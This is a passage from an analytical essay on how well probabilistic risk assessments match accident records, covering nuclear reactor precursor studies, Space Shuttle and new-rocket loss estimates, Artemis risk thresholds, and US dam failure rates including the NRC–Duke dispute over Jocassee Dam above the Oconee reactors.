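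Assuming that more repairs succeed lowers the estimate, but a very low estimate is hard to reconcile with the accident record. At WASH-1400's frequency, the chance of a core damage accident in the study's 432 reactor-years was about 2 percent, but one occurred.

The NRC's own staff also objected that the study gave Three Mile Island a weight of 1. Suppose ten events each have a 1 in 10 chance of ending in core damage, and one of them does. The expected number of accidents is 1, but if the analyst scores the accident as 1 and each of the nine near misses as 0.1, the total is 1.9. The total is too high because the analyst has scored the accident by its outcome and the near misses by their probability. Wheatley and colleagues make the same point, noting that the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island might have closed.

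Joseph Minarick told the same meeting that the estimate might be three times too high for another reason. The calculation had treated linked failures in each event tree as independent.

Other errors made the estimate too low. The staff pointed out that the study had given a low probability to an event at Davis-Besse that closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. Minarick replied that the plant's report contained too little detail about how the emergency cooling had been reduced. When Oak Ridge rechecked a tenth of the 19,400 reports, it found four more precursors and estimated that it had identified 83 percent of the total.

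William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre that did the work, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high. He thought it quite likely that the difference from WASH-1400's estimate was not statistically significant. The uncertainty was too wide for the study to establish the accident frequency of the 1970s. Its more lasting contribution was a way to track changes in risk without data from further meltdowns.

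### What precursors show since Three Mile Island

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's next study, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covered 1980 and 1981 and found signs of a lower average frequency than in the previous decade. Wheatley and colleagues extended the analysis to later decades and found that the US estimate fell by about two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, which they credit to the equipment changes and other lessons that followed the accident.

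For US reactors from 1980 onwards, Wheatley and colleagues estimate a core damage frequency of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, very close to the average of the owners' PRAs. For northern and western Europe and Canada combined, their estimate for the whole operating history is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. For eastern Europe it is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, even without Chernobyl. The figures outside the United States are rough because they were derived from official severity ratings rather than detailed studies of each event.

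The American figure is the best evidence that recent PRAs are about right on average, but it is only partly independent of them. It is based on initiating events and equipment failures that happened, but PRA models supply the chance that each would have led to core damage. If a model underestimates the chance of losing the remaining safety systems in some way, it will also understate the precursor's severity. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that the agency's models did not capture 30 percent of US precursors from 2000 to 2010. They also warn that their method may miss much of the risk from rare, extreme events.

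The NRC still runs the programme. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 10 precursors for 2024 and 74 for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. The threshold for most events is now a core damage probability of one in a million. Only two of the 74 reached 1 in 10,000. Oak Ridge estimated that 52 events in the 1970s reached 1 in 1,000, in less than half as many reactor-years. Methods have changed too much for an exact comparison, but better methods alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

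Over the past decade, however, the programme's index of total precursor risk has shown no significant trend. The two most serious events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the decade's precursor risk, so one serious event can add more risk than years of minor faults. Failures of emergency diesel generators have become more common, with 16 precursors involving them in three years, equal to the highest number in the programme's history.

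### Why Japanese estimates are so low

An average can look about right even when the PRAs of particular plants or countries contain large errors. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 11 Japanese pressurised water reactors with 26 American ones of the same generation. To make the figures comparable, they included only accidents that start inside the plant during power operation, and removed the contribution of internal flooding where they could identify it.

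The Japanese core damage frequencies averaged 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, about a tenth of the 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ reported for the American plants. (The American values listed in the same source average about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which would be about seven times the Japanese average.) The lowest Japanese figure, 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ for two reactors at Takahama, is below the 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ calculated for a new design, the US-APWR.

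Narukawa and colleagues looked for physical differences that might explain the gap. After Fukushima, Japanese owners installed additional emergency equipment, including a separate protected facility at each plant. An earlier assessment found that this facility roughly halves the core damage frequency. Takahama 3 and 4 also switch automatically to a second source of cooling water when the first runs low, which removes an opportunity for operator error, but some American plants do the same.

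Japanese analysts also use lower failure rates in their PRAs for several important components, including diesel generators and some pumps. Some of these rates are about a tenth as high. Narukawa and colleagues could not calculate how much of the gap this explains. They found no single factor large enough to account for all of it and conclude that the low figures should not be read as direct measures of safety.

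Fukushima does not settle whether these figures are too low, because the comparison leaves out tsunamis. Changes in the Japanese estimates are better evidence. For many of the plants, the current figures are higher than those from 2004, even though the owners have since added safety equipment, so the earlier PRAs were most likely too optimistic. Narukawa and colleagues suspect that those PRAs used data and assumptions that analysts could not adequately defend. They connect this with what Apostolakis has called Japan's "10⁻⁶ culture".

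## Spaceflight: the Space Shuttle and new rockets

The Space Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two of them ended in a loss of crew, an accident that kills the crew. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003. The average was about 1 loss in 68 missions, frequent enough to test some of the risk estimates within a single programme. Those estimates ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000.

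### The Apollo estimate

NASA's PRA for Apollo put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", according to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The agency's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. The large uncertainties that Bartel mentions may also have contributed to the decision.

Apollo then did far better than the PRA had calculated. A fire killed three astronauts during a launch pad rehearsal in 1967, but no crew died in flight. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded, and the crew of the seventh, Apollo 13, got home after an oxygen tank exploded. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of six or more successes was about 1 in 10 million. If the 5 percent described the programme as a whole, its success is much weaker evidence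 that the calculation was wrong, since events with a 1 in 20 chance do sometimes happen.

Jones credits Apollo's success to the engineers' awareness of the danger, which led them to plan cautiously and check every detail. If Jones is right, the PRA may have been a fair description of a spacecraft that the engineers then improved. But bad failure data could have produced the same gap between the PRA and the flight record, and we can't tell from the flight record which explanation is correct.

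Jones also blames Challenger on the decision to stop calculating risk. Jones argues that without a PRA, the Shuttle's designers accepted dangers that Apollo had avoided, placing the crew beside the rockets instead of above them and providing no escape system. A PRA might well have changed those choices. The argument is weaker for the 1980s, when NASA had estimates of the Shuttle's risk and disregarded the highest ones.

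### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

NASA needed those estimates because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium that an accident could have scattered. Jones reports that the first study found the greatest risk in the solid-fuel boosters, the two large rockets attached to the Shuttle's fuel tank. Such rockets had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA used its "engineering judgment" and assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, apparently on the sponsor's instructions.

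In 1982 the J. H. Wiggins Company gave a range for the risk of losing a crew that ran between the same two figures. This estimate also rested on engineering judgement, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. In 1983 R. K. Weatherwax of SERA Inc. reworked the Wiggins approach, making more use of failure data, and arrived at about 1 in 35.

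Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. Special care might bring it below 1 in 100, he thought, but 1 in 1,000 probably could not be achieved. NASA officials objected that the count covered uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close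 to 1 or that it should be.

After Challenger, a review for NASA recommended that the agency estimate how often it would lose a Shuttle. The review's appendix, the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, distinguished between "psychological" confidence, based on belief in one's own competence, and "engineering" confidence, based on evidence. NASA's first in-house PRA of the Shuttle followed in 1995. The table uses the Poisson test to compare the estimates with the accident record.

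| Estimate of loss of crew per mission | How analysts made it | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, before Challenger: 1 in 100,000 | Judgement | 0.001 | 1 in a million |
| Wiggins, 1982, low end: 1 in 10,000 | Judgement | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Wiggins, 1982, high end: 1 in 1,000 | Judgement | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| Weatherwax, 1983: 1 in 35 | More use of failure data | 3.9 | 90% |
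| NASA, 1995: 1 in 131 | PRA of ascent, entry and landing, limited to the propulsion and three other systems | 1.0 | 28% |
| NASA, 1998 (unpublished): 1 in 234 | Similar, but without integrating the parts of the vehicle | 0.6 | 11% |
| NASA, 2003 to 2010: 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRAs, including time in orbit | 1.5 to 2.2 | 44% to 65% |

The record rules out the managers' figure and the entire Wiggins range. Weatherwax's estimate was on the high side, but if it was right, there was still a 26 percent chance of two or fewer losses. Weatherwax's and the working engineers' estimates were both within a factor of two of the average loss rate. So the information needed for a reasonable estimate existed before Challenger, at least as far as the history of other rockets could provide it.

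The agreement in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the analysts knew about both accidents. The *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, gives a mean of 1 in 85, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. It compares this with the two losses in the first 129 flights, or 1 in 65, and reports close agreement between the model and flight history.

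Flights made after an estimate are a fairer test of it. The Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without a loss. The chance of that was 77 percent if the risk per flight was 1 in 85, and still 32 percent if it was 1 in 20. The Shuttle flew 42 times after the 1998 estimate, including the flight on which Columbia was lost, and that estimate implied a 16 percent chance of at least one loss. These results are consistent with the PRAs, but they would also be consistent with almost any estimate of roughly the right size.

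### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

The Shuttle's risk also changed a great deal over 30 years. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the latest PRA and everything NASA had learned to estimate the risk retrospectively at important points in the programme. It put the risk of the first flight at about 1 in 12.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps, rather than falling steadily with each flight as people usually expect of a new vehicle. Hamlin also found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. Benjamin and colleagues give the sizes of the later steps. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. In the late 1990s, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80 percent. Changes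 after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent.

A risk of 1 in 12 implies about 2.1 losses in the first 25 flights, when NASA lost one Shuttle. If every later flight had a risk of only 1 in 90, the lowest of the post-Columbia figures, the expected total for the programme is 3.3. The actual total of two is compatible with that, since the chance of two or fewer losses would have been about 36 percent. But the close match between the 2009 PRA and the historical average would then be partly luck, because the average combines later flights with early ones that were several times more dangerous.

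Benjamin and colleagues used Hamlin's results to estimate how much a thorough PRA at the time would have underestimated the risk. To remove what the two accidents had taught, they took the list of scenarios for the first flight and replaced the probabilities for a solid rocket failure and for debris striking the Shuttle during ascent with modern values, about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 940. The total risk for that flight fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The risk with hindsight was about 5 times the risk without it just before Challenger, and about 3 times just before the 87th flight, in 1997.

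They attribute the difference to "unknown and underappreciated" risks, NASA's name for scenarios that are missing from a PRA or given far too low a probability. They use such factors to argue for a safety margin on PRA results.

The factors of 5 and 3 compare one PRA with another, not a PRA with the accident record. The lower figure is also a reconstruction, which assumes that analysts in 1981 would have rated the old booster joints and foam as safe as modern analysts rated the redesigned ones. Weatherwax's actual estimate of 1 in 35 suggests that the reconstruction is reasonable for a careful analyst, but the managers' figure was thousands of times lower.

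Hindsight can also distort the higher figure. After an accident, analysts examine its cause closely and usually raise its estimated probability, but they have no such reason to raise the estimate for an equally likely accident that never occurred. The true factor just before Challenger could therefore have been smaller than 5, if the accidents were bad luck, or larger, if the Shuttle had other serious dangers that happened not to cause an accident.

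### Two hazards that NASA knew about

Both accidents came from known hazards. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. On several flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them. Engineers knew the rings could fail at low temperatures and warned against launching on an unusually cold day.

Managers had discounted the erosion by claiming "a safety factor of three". On one earlier flight it had reached a third of the ring's radius, and in an experiment the ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. If a new bridge's normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

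NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, which relied on a curve fitted to data. Some of the data points were twice as high as the curve, so the next flight could easily have had twice the predicted erosion, even if the rest of the model was accurate.

The other argument for flying was that earlier flights had returned safely, but 24 safe flights are weak evidence. With 95 percent confidence, they rule out only a risk above about 12 percent per flight. According to Jones, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA had gradually come to treat the erosion as normal, and that the managers who accepted it were following the agency's rules.

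Columbia's history was similar. Foam had broken off the fuel tank and damaged Shuttles on earlier flights. On Columbia's last launch, a piece punctured the leading edge of the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during reentry. Benjamin and colleagues write that NASA had not adequately tested its models of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions. They attribute the underestimates of risk before both accidents largely to such weak validation and to overconfidence after earlier successes.

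A PRA can list a hazard like this and still greatly underestimate the total risk. The accident can also expose an error elsewhere in the model. After Columbia, engineers reassessed how much damage the wing panels could survive. Hamlin and colleagues report that the new values would have roughly doubled the estimated risk from small meteoroids and orbital debris if NASA had not also introduced inspections, repairs in orbit and a way to rescue the crew.

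### The first flights of new rockets

Feynman tried to allow for problems that nobody had found yet. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 of those failures came in the first half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this came to a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The manufacturer's engineers had estimated the total risk, from known and unknown problems, at 1 in 10,000. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, but 135 missions are too few to show that Feynman's guess was too high.

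Whole rockets also fail most often when they are new. Benjamin and colleagues compiled the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among systems with at least five launches, the first five launches of each totaled 75, of which 21 failed (28 percent). Across all 19 systems, 251 of 3,665 launches failed (7 percent). These were failures to reach orbit, nearly all without people on board. A crew may survive such a failure if the spacecraft can escape.

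| Launch system | Failures in first five launches | Failures in all launches to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | 3 | 88 of 1,573 (6%) |
| Atlas | 3 | 39 of 297 (13%) |
| Delta | 1 | 14 of 271 (5%) |
| Ariane | 2 | 8 of 117 (7%) |
| Space Shuttle | 0 | 1 of 94 (1%) |

Delta did better than Atlas at the start because its designers had built it from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches. For the early rockets and the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves in which the probability of a loss halves after about 40 flights. They attribute this to the policy of fixing each problem once its cause is known. A smooth curve fits poorly with Hamlin's finding that the Shuttle's risk hardly changed for 25 flights and once went up.

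The fourfold difference between early and overall failure rates shows how wrong a PRA can be if it describes a mature rocket and someone applies it to a new one. It doesn't measure an error in PRA, because most of these rockets never had one. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) says that PRAs of launch vehicles typically describe a mature rocket. They leave out or underestimate design errors, faulty installation and poor quality control, which testing and early flights tend to expose.

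Cross and Vesely counted failures on the first and second flights of American rockets since 1980, including substantially modified versions of older ones. They included only developers with at least five earlier successful launches. Of 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10. This rate is much lower than 28 percent, partly because the developers were experienced and some of the rockets were modified versions of older ones.

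They then estimated the risk for a hypothetical rocket with three engines and two solid motors on the first stage and two engines on the second. For each type of part, they took its failure rate on early flights and adjusted for how many the rocket had. Upper-stage engines, for example, had failed 3 times in 148 uses, which gives about a 4 percent chance that at least one of two fails. Combining all the parts gave a 13 percent chance of failure on the first flight, or 1 in 7.5. After ten flights without a failure, the estimate fell to 1 in 75, a tenfold drop that can occur even if the rocket's design has hardly changed.

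### Commercial crew and Artemis

NASA now publishes limits on the risk to crews. For flights to the International Space Station by private companies, the overall limit is 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission, according to *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk*, an investor's newsletter. The limits for ascent and entry are 1 in 1,000 each, which leaves about 1 in 590 for the months in between. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general gave the overall limit as 1 in 200.

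The same watchdog report covered Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* lists NASA's risk thresholds for the first two landings as 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. For comparison, the report put the risk at 1 in 10 for Apollo and 1 in 70 for the Shuttle. A threshold is the most risk that NASA will accept, so NASA still needs the same kind of PRA as before to show that a mission meets it.

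NASA declined to give a risk figure for Artemis II, the first crewed flight of the programme. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that about half of new rockets had succeeded on their first flights (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). In the records that Benjamin and colleagues compiled, 14 of 19 first flights succeeded. Honeycutt put the chance of Artemis II not going to plan between 1 in 2 and 1 in 50, though not going to plan includes much more than losing the crew.

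Honeycutt also doubted how NASA's models rank the causes of accidents. They rank small meteoroids and orbital debris as the largest danger to crews, but the damage that destroyed both Shuttles began during launch. The 2009 Shuttle PRA had the same ranking, with 31 percent of the risk from meteoroids and orbital debris, 10 percent from debris during ascent and 6 percent from the solid rocket motors. Two accidents are too few to refute this ranking. If meteoroids and orbital debris had made up 31 percent of the risk throughout the programme, there would have been a 48 percent chance that they caused neither loss. NASA had also reduced the two dangers that caused the accidents before analysts calculated those shares.

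The uncrewed Artemis I flight of 2022 exposed several problems. Charred material came off the heat shield in a way engineers had not expected, and bolts between two parts of the spacecraft melted and eroded. NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also counted 24 faults in electrical power distribution, which NASA attributed to radiation. Artemis II launched in April 2026 and carried four astronauts around the Moon and back. In October, NASA (2026) reported that further analysis had confirmed that the Artemis II heat shield performed as expected.

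One safe return is almost no evidence about the risk of losing a crew. It was 97 percent likely if the risk was 1 in 30 and 90 percent likely if the risk was 1 in 10. The commercial record is longer but still short. By early 2026, SpaceX had flown people in its Dragon capsule about twenty times without losing a crew. Twenty safe flights in a row are 90 percent likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 200 and 36 percent likely if it is 1 in 20.

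## Dams: historical failure rates and site estimates

American dams have failed thousands of times, so analysts can measure a base rate, the average failure frequency across all dams, instead of inferring it from a handful of accidents. Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023), in *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, combined the federal inventory of more than 90,000 dams with a database of past failures. They counted 2,694 failures in 5,628,516 dam-years, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ per dam-year (about 1 in 2,100). With so many failures, chance alone would move the rate by only about 3 percent either way, so flaws in the data are a much larger source of error.

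### What the base rate includes

The average covers very different dams.

| Group | Failures | Dam-years | Failures per dam-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years old | 829 | 452,584 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 to 10 years | 310 | 451,014 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 to 50 years | 613 | 2,327,418 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 to 100 years | 548 | 1,286,753 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 to 200 years | 136 | 224,142 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Concrete | 187 | 530,391 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
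| Earthfill | 2,196 | 4,857,697 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rockfill | 111 | 77,274 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Timber | 63 | 16,163 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

A new dam is about seven times as likely to fail in a given year as one between 20 and 50 years old. The failure rate rises again after 50 years, but only for earthfill and rockfill dams.

Many old failures that killed nobody were probably never recorded. Dupuis and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the share of failures that cause deaths has stayed constant, which raised the count of failures from 2,543 to 2,694. They call the assumption dubious, and the correction looks too small. Dams built since 1990 have a failure rate of 1.4 × 10⁻³, more than seven times that of dams built between 1950 and 1970. Age explains only part of the difference. If dams had been built at a steady pace since 1990 and had failed at the average rate for their age, the rate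 would be about 8 × 10⁻⁴. Dupuis and colleagues think the main reason is better reporting, in which case the rates for older dams are too low.

Other flaws push the rate up. The failures database may include dams that the inventory leaves out, which adds failures without adding dam-years. It also counts every failure equally, from a minor uncontrolled release of water to a disaster. Dupuis and colleagues describe their rates as order-of-magnitude figures.

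The failure rate also depends on what counts as a dam. Water Power Magazine's *Frequency of occurrence of dam failures reported in the literature* lists older published rates from 4 × 10⁻⁵ per dam-year in Japan to 7 × 10⁻⁴ in one American study, with an average of 4 × 10⁻⁴. That average gives each study equal weight. Dividing total failures by total dam-years instead gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, because the Japanese study covers 30 million dam-years, a hundred times as many as any other.

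Counting only large dams removes some of these problems but not all. Ferrante, Bensi and Mitman, in *Uncertainty Analysis for Large Dam Failure Frequencies Based on Historical Data*, counted 139 failures in 512,745 dam-years among American dams at least 40 feet high and built since 1900, a rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per dam-year. Some of the failed dams had no recorded completion date. Leaving those out lowered the rate to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and also leaving out failures in a dam's first ten years lowered it to 9 × 10⁻⁵. Both exclusions are reasonable, and together they reduced the estimate by a factor of three.

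The record does not support Ferrante and colleagues' expectation that the largest dams would be better maintained and fail less often. Dams between 100 and 200 feet high failed at a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, compared with 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for those between 40 and 100 feet.

### How engineers estimate one dam

An owner deciding whether to repair a dam needs to know that dam's condition, such as whether its drains are blocked, and a base rate doesn't provide this. Engineers therefore carry out a potential failure mode analysis, in which a team reads the design and construction records, inspects the dam and lists the ways it could fail. They describe each failure mode as a chain of steps, from the initial cause to the release of the reservoir, and set aside any modes they consider impossible or negligible. For the rest, they draw an event tree and agree on a probability for each step.

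Suppose the team is worried that water seeping through an earth dam will carry soil away until a hole forms. They estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that this erosion starts. A filter, a layer of sand meant to trap the soil, has a 0.1 chance of failing. The hole then has a 0.5 chance of staying open and growing, and there is a 0.2 chance that nobody stops it in time. Multiplying these gives a 10⁻⁵ chance per year that the dam fails this way. The team repeats this for the other failure modes and adds up the results.

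Leak records may help with the starting frequency, but most of the other numbers are judgements. Teams often describe each likelihood in words, then convert the words to probabilities using a standard scale, on which "unlikely" typically means 0.1 and "very unlikely" means 0.01. If the team in the example judged the filter very unlikely to fail, rather than unlikely, the estimate would fall tenfold.

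Analysts can use base rates to check these judgements or replace them. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns many large dams in the western United States, has used historical failure rates for categories of dams to help decide which dams to renovate. Ferrante and colleagues see generic rates as a screening tool for dams that have no detailed study, and accept that such a study could give a higher or lower figure.

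### The dam above the Oconee reactors

Jocassee Dam, a 385-foot embankment of earth and rock in South Carolina, stands upstream of the three Oconee nuclear reactors. Duke Energy owns the dam and the reactors. If the dam collapsed, the flood could disable the equipment that cools the reactors, so the dam's failure frequency is an input to the reactors' PRA.

The PRA that Duke and an industry research centre published in 1984 used the record of similar dams. Its median estimates of the failure rate were 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year from data since 1900 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ from data since 1960. These figures appear in *NRC Relicensing Crisis at Oconee Nuclear Station* (Mitman, 2021), a critical history written for two groups opposing the renewal of Oconee's licences. Mitman had worked on the case as an NRC risk analyst. By 1995 Duke was using 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

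The NRC reexamined the figure after inspectors found an opening in Oconee's flood wall and Duke appealed the resulting penalty finding. In 2007 the agency put Jocassee Dam's failure frequency at 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Three years later, its staff documented a fuller calculation in *Generic Failure Rate Evaluation for Jocassee Dam* (Vail, Ferrante and Mitman 2010). The report counted failures since 1900 of American dams that were more than 50 feet high and made wholly or partly of rockfill. It excluded dams that failed during construction or within a few years of it, because Jocassee had been in service since the 1970s. That left six failures in 21,490 dam-years for comparable dams, a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

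They then repeated the estimate with the updating method for gamma priors. All large American dams built since 1900 had 84 failures in 260,960 dam-years, again without early failures, which is a rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The staff chose a prior with that mean and a wide range, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. Its parameters were 0.8333 failures and 2,589 dam-years. Adding the rockfill record gave:

(0.8333 + 6) / (2,589 + 21,490) = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ per dam-year

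The 90 percent range was 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. The method gives a useful range but is a weak check on the estimate, because the prior has so little weight that it could hardly have changed the result, and most of the six failures were probably among the 84 used to form the prior.

In *DRA/APOB's documentation of the generic dam failure frequency*, Laur (2010) reviewed a draft and could not reproduce its Bayesian result, instead getting about half the frequency. The staff revised the document, and the parameters in the final version produce the stated mean.

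### Why the estimates differ tenfold

The main reason is that Duke's figure left out several kinds of failure. According to NRC's *Underestimate of Dam Failure Frequency Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2009), a draft notice to reactor owners, the 1984 study excluded earthquakes, overtopping (water flowing over the dam), leaks along pipes running through the dam, and spillway failures during floods. The staff objected that an analyst should exclude a failure mode only if it is physically impossible. A later version by Ferrante points out that these exclusions remove most of the ways in which dams have historically failed. Philip, a colleague who reviewed that version, replied that it looked good (*Draft IN on Dam Failure Rates*, 2010).

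The 1984 study also used a formula in which failure rates fall as the industry gains experience. The 2009 draft gives the study's mean as only 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so comparing a median with a mean does not explain the gap.

Duke excluded earthquakes because it analysed them separately, and overtopping because it argued that the largest plausible storm could not overtop the dam. NRC's *Jocassee Overtopping Notes* list cameras that monitor the water level, weekly checks of the spillway gates and a spillway designed to release water before it reaches the top of the dam. The notes conclude that overtopping cannot be ruled out statistically but is probably not a major contributor at Jocassee. Mitman reports that by 2016 NRC staff had accepted that neither overtopping nor an earthquake was a reasonable way for this dam to fail. A rate that includes flood failures is therefore probably too high for Jocassee,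 but nobody has measured by how much.

The NRC's calculation also had a mismatch between its failures and its dam-years. The failures included dams made of a mixture of earth and rockfill, but the dam-years came only from dams that the federal inventory lists as rockfill. This makes the rate too high. The four failures since 1940 show how much depends on such choices:

| Dam and year of failure | Type | What happened |
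|---|---|---|
| Kern Brothers, 1949 | Earth and rockfill | The fill settled too much |
| Skagway, 1965 | Rockfill | Failed during a flood |
| Dresser No. 4, 1975 | Earth and rockfill (mine waste) | Seepage carried soil away |
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | Rockfill | Pumps overfilled the reservoir |

Taum Sauk is the only failure left if the count includes only dams listed as rockfill and excludes failures caused by floods. It is relevant to Jocassee because Duke also pumps water uphill there to store energy. One failure in the 13,889 dam-years since 1940 is a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ per dam-year. Duke's estimate from the same starting year was 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which implies a 20 percent chance of at least one failure over those dam-years. The staff's own count was six failures since 1900. If Duke's figure of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ were correct, the chance of that many would be about 1 in 75,000.

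The broadest comparison decisively refutes Duke's estimate. The strictest does not, but it has too little data to support any figure. The 2009 draft used a larger sample, with 25 failures of large rockfill and earth dams, and got 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Duke's dam may be ten times safer than average, but the failure record does not show this, so the case for it has to come from engineering evidence about the dam. Jocassee's own history does not help, because even at the NRC's rate a dam has a 99 percent chance of surviving its first 50 years.

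The difference between the two dam failure rates greatly changes the estimated risk to the reactors. In 1995 Duke calculated that random failures of the dam, those without a flood or earthquake, would cause core damage 7 × 10⁻⁶ times per year. Given Duke's failure rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, that implies a chance of about one in two that a collapse would damage a core. Using the NRC's rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ instead would raise the core damage frequency to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. This exceeds both the 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ that Duke gave in 1998 for all causes combined and the US objective of 10⁻⁴.

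NRC (2011) briefing slides note that other reactor owners also used the low estimate, directly or indirectly, and that most of them dismissed dam failures without further analysis. The estimate was calculated for one dam, with exclusions based on that dam's design, but they used it as a generic figure. The NRC warned reactor owners about it in March 2012.

### Counting only catastrophic failures

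NRC staff also disagreed about which failures to count. A draft by the agency's research office gave a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for all failures of large dams and about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for "notable" (major or catastrophic) ones. The agency's risk analysts objected that the lower figure lacked a sufficient basis, and the research office removed it. In an email exchange about the draft, *information needed*, Ferrante (2010) worried that the remaining references to notable failures could be misused to justify a low frequency, but thought the research office had a point, since not every dam failure has severe consequences for a plant miles away.

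The research office was asking the right question for a reactor PRA, because a partial failure that drains slowly would not flood Oconee and counting it overstates the danger. But the records often don't show how severe a failure was, and Ferrante and colleagues later found events listed as failures that might be better described as incidents. An analyst who decides case by case which failures were catastrophic can easily produce a low rate without meaning to. Even the disputed figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵ was two to four times Duke's estimate.

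The same shortage of data limited attempts to split the rate by cause. NRC's *Oconee Flood Issue Jocassee Dam Failure Frequency*, a set of briefing slides, bases the frequency of random or "sunny day" failures on two catastrophic cases, Skagway and Frenchman Dam in Montana. In Vail and colleagues' table, both dams failed during floods. Vail and colleagues excluded Frenchman from their count because it had failed a year after completion.

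Duke has since improved Oconee's flood defences, and the NRC found them adequate in 2016, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Agrees Modifications to South Carolina Nuclear Plant Adequate If Dam Fails* (2016). Mitman argues that they fall short of the flood depth of about 19 feet that the NRC had adopted in 2011. Duke replied that his report contained significant factual errors. His clients, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, dispute this in *Petitioners' Reply to Oppositions by Duke Energy Corp. and NRC Staff*. The NRC has renewed the reactors' licences into the 2050s, and an appeal by the two groups was before the commissioners in 2026 (NRC voting records, 2026).

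### Failures that followed formal reviews

At Jocassee, the argument was about which known failure modes to include. In two recent American cases, teams conducting failure mode analyses missed or underrated the mechanism that later caused the damage.

In February 2017, the concrete chute of the main spillway broke apart at Oroville Dam in California, the tallest dam in the United States. Operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, and the lake rose until water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water eroded the hillside below so quickly that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave, though the dam itself did not fail.

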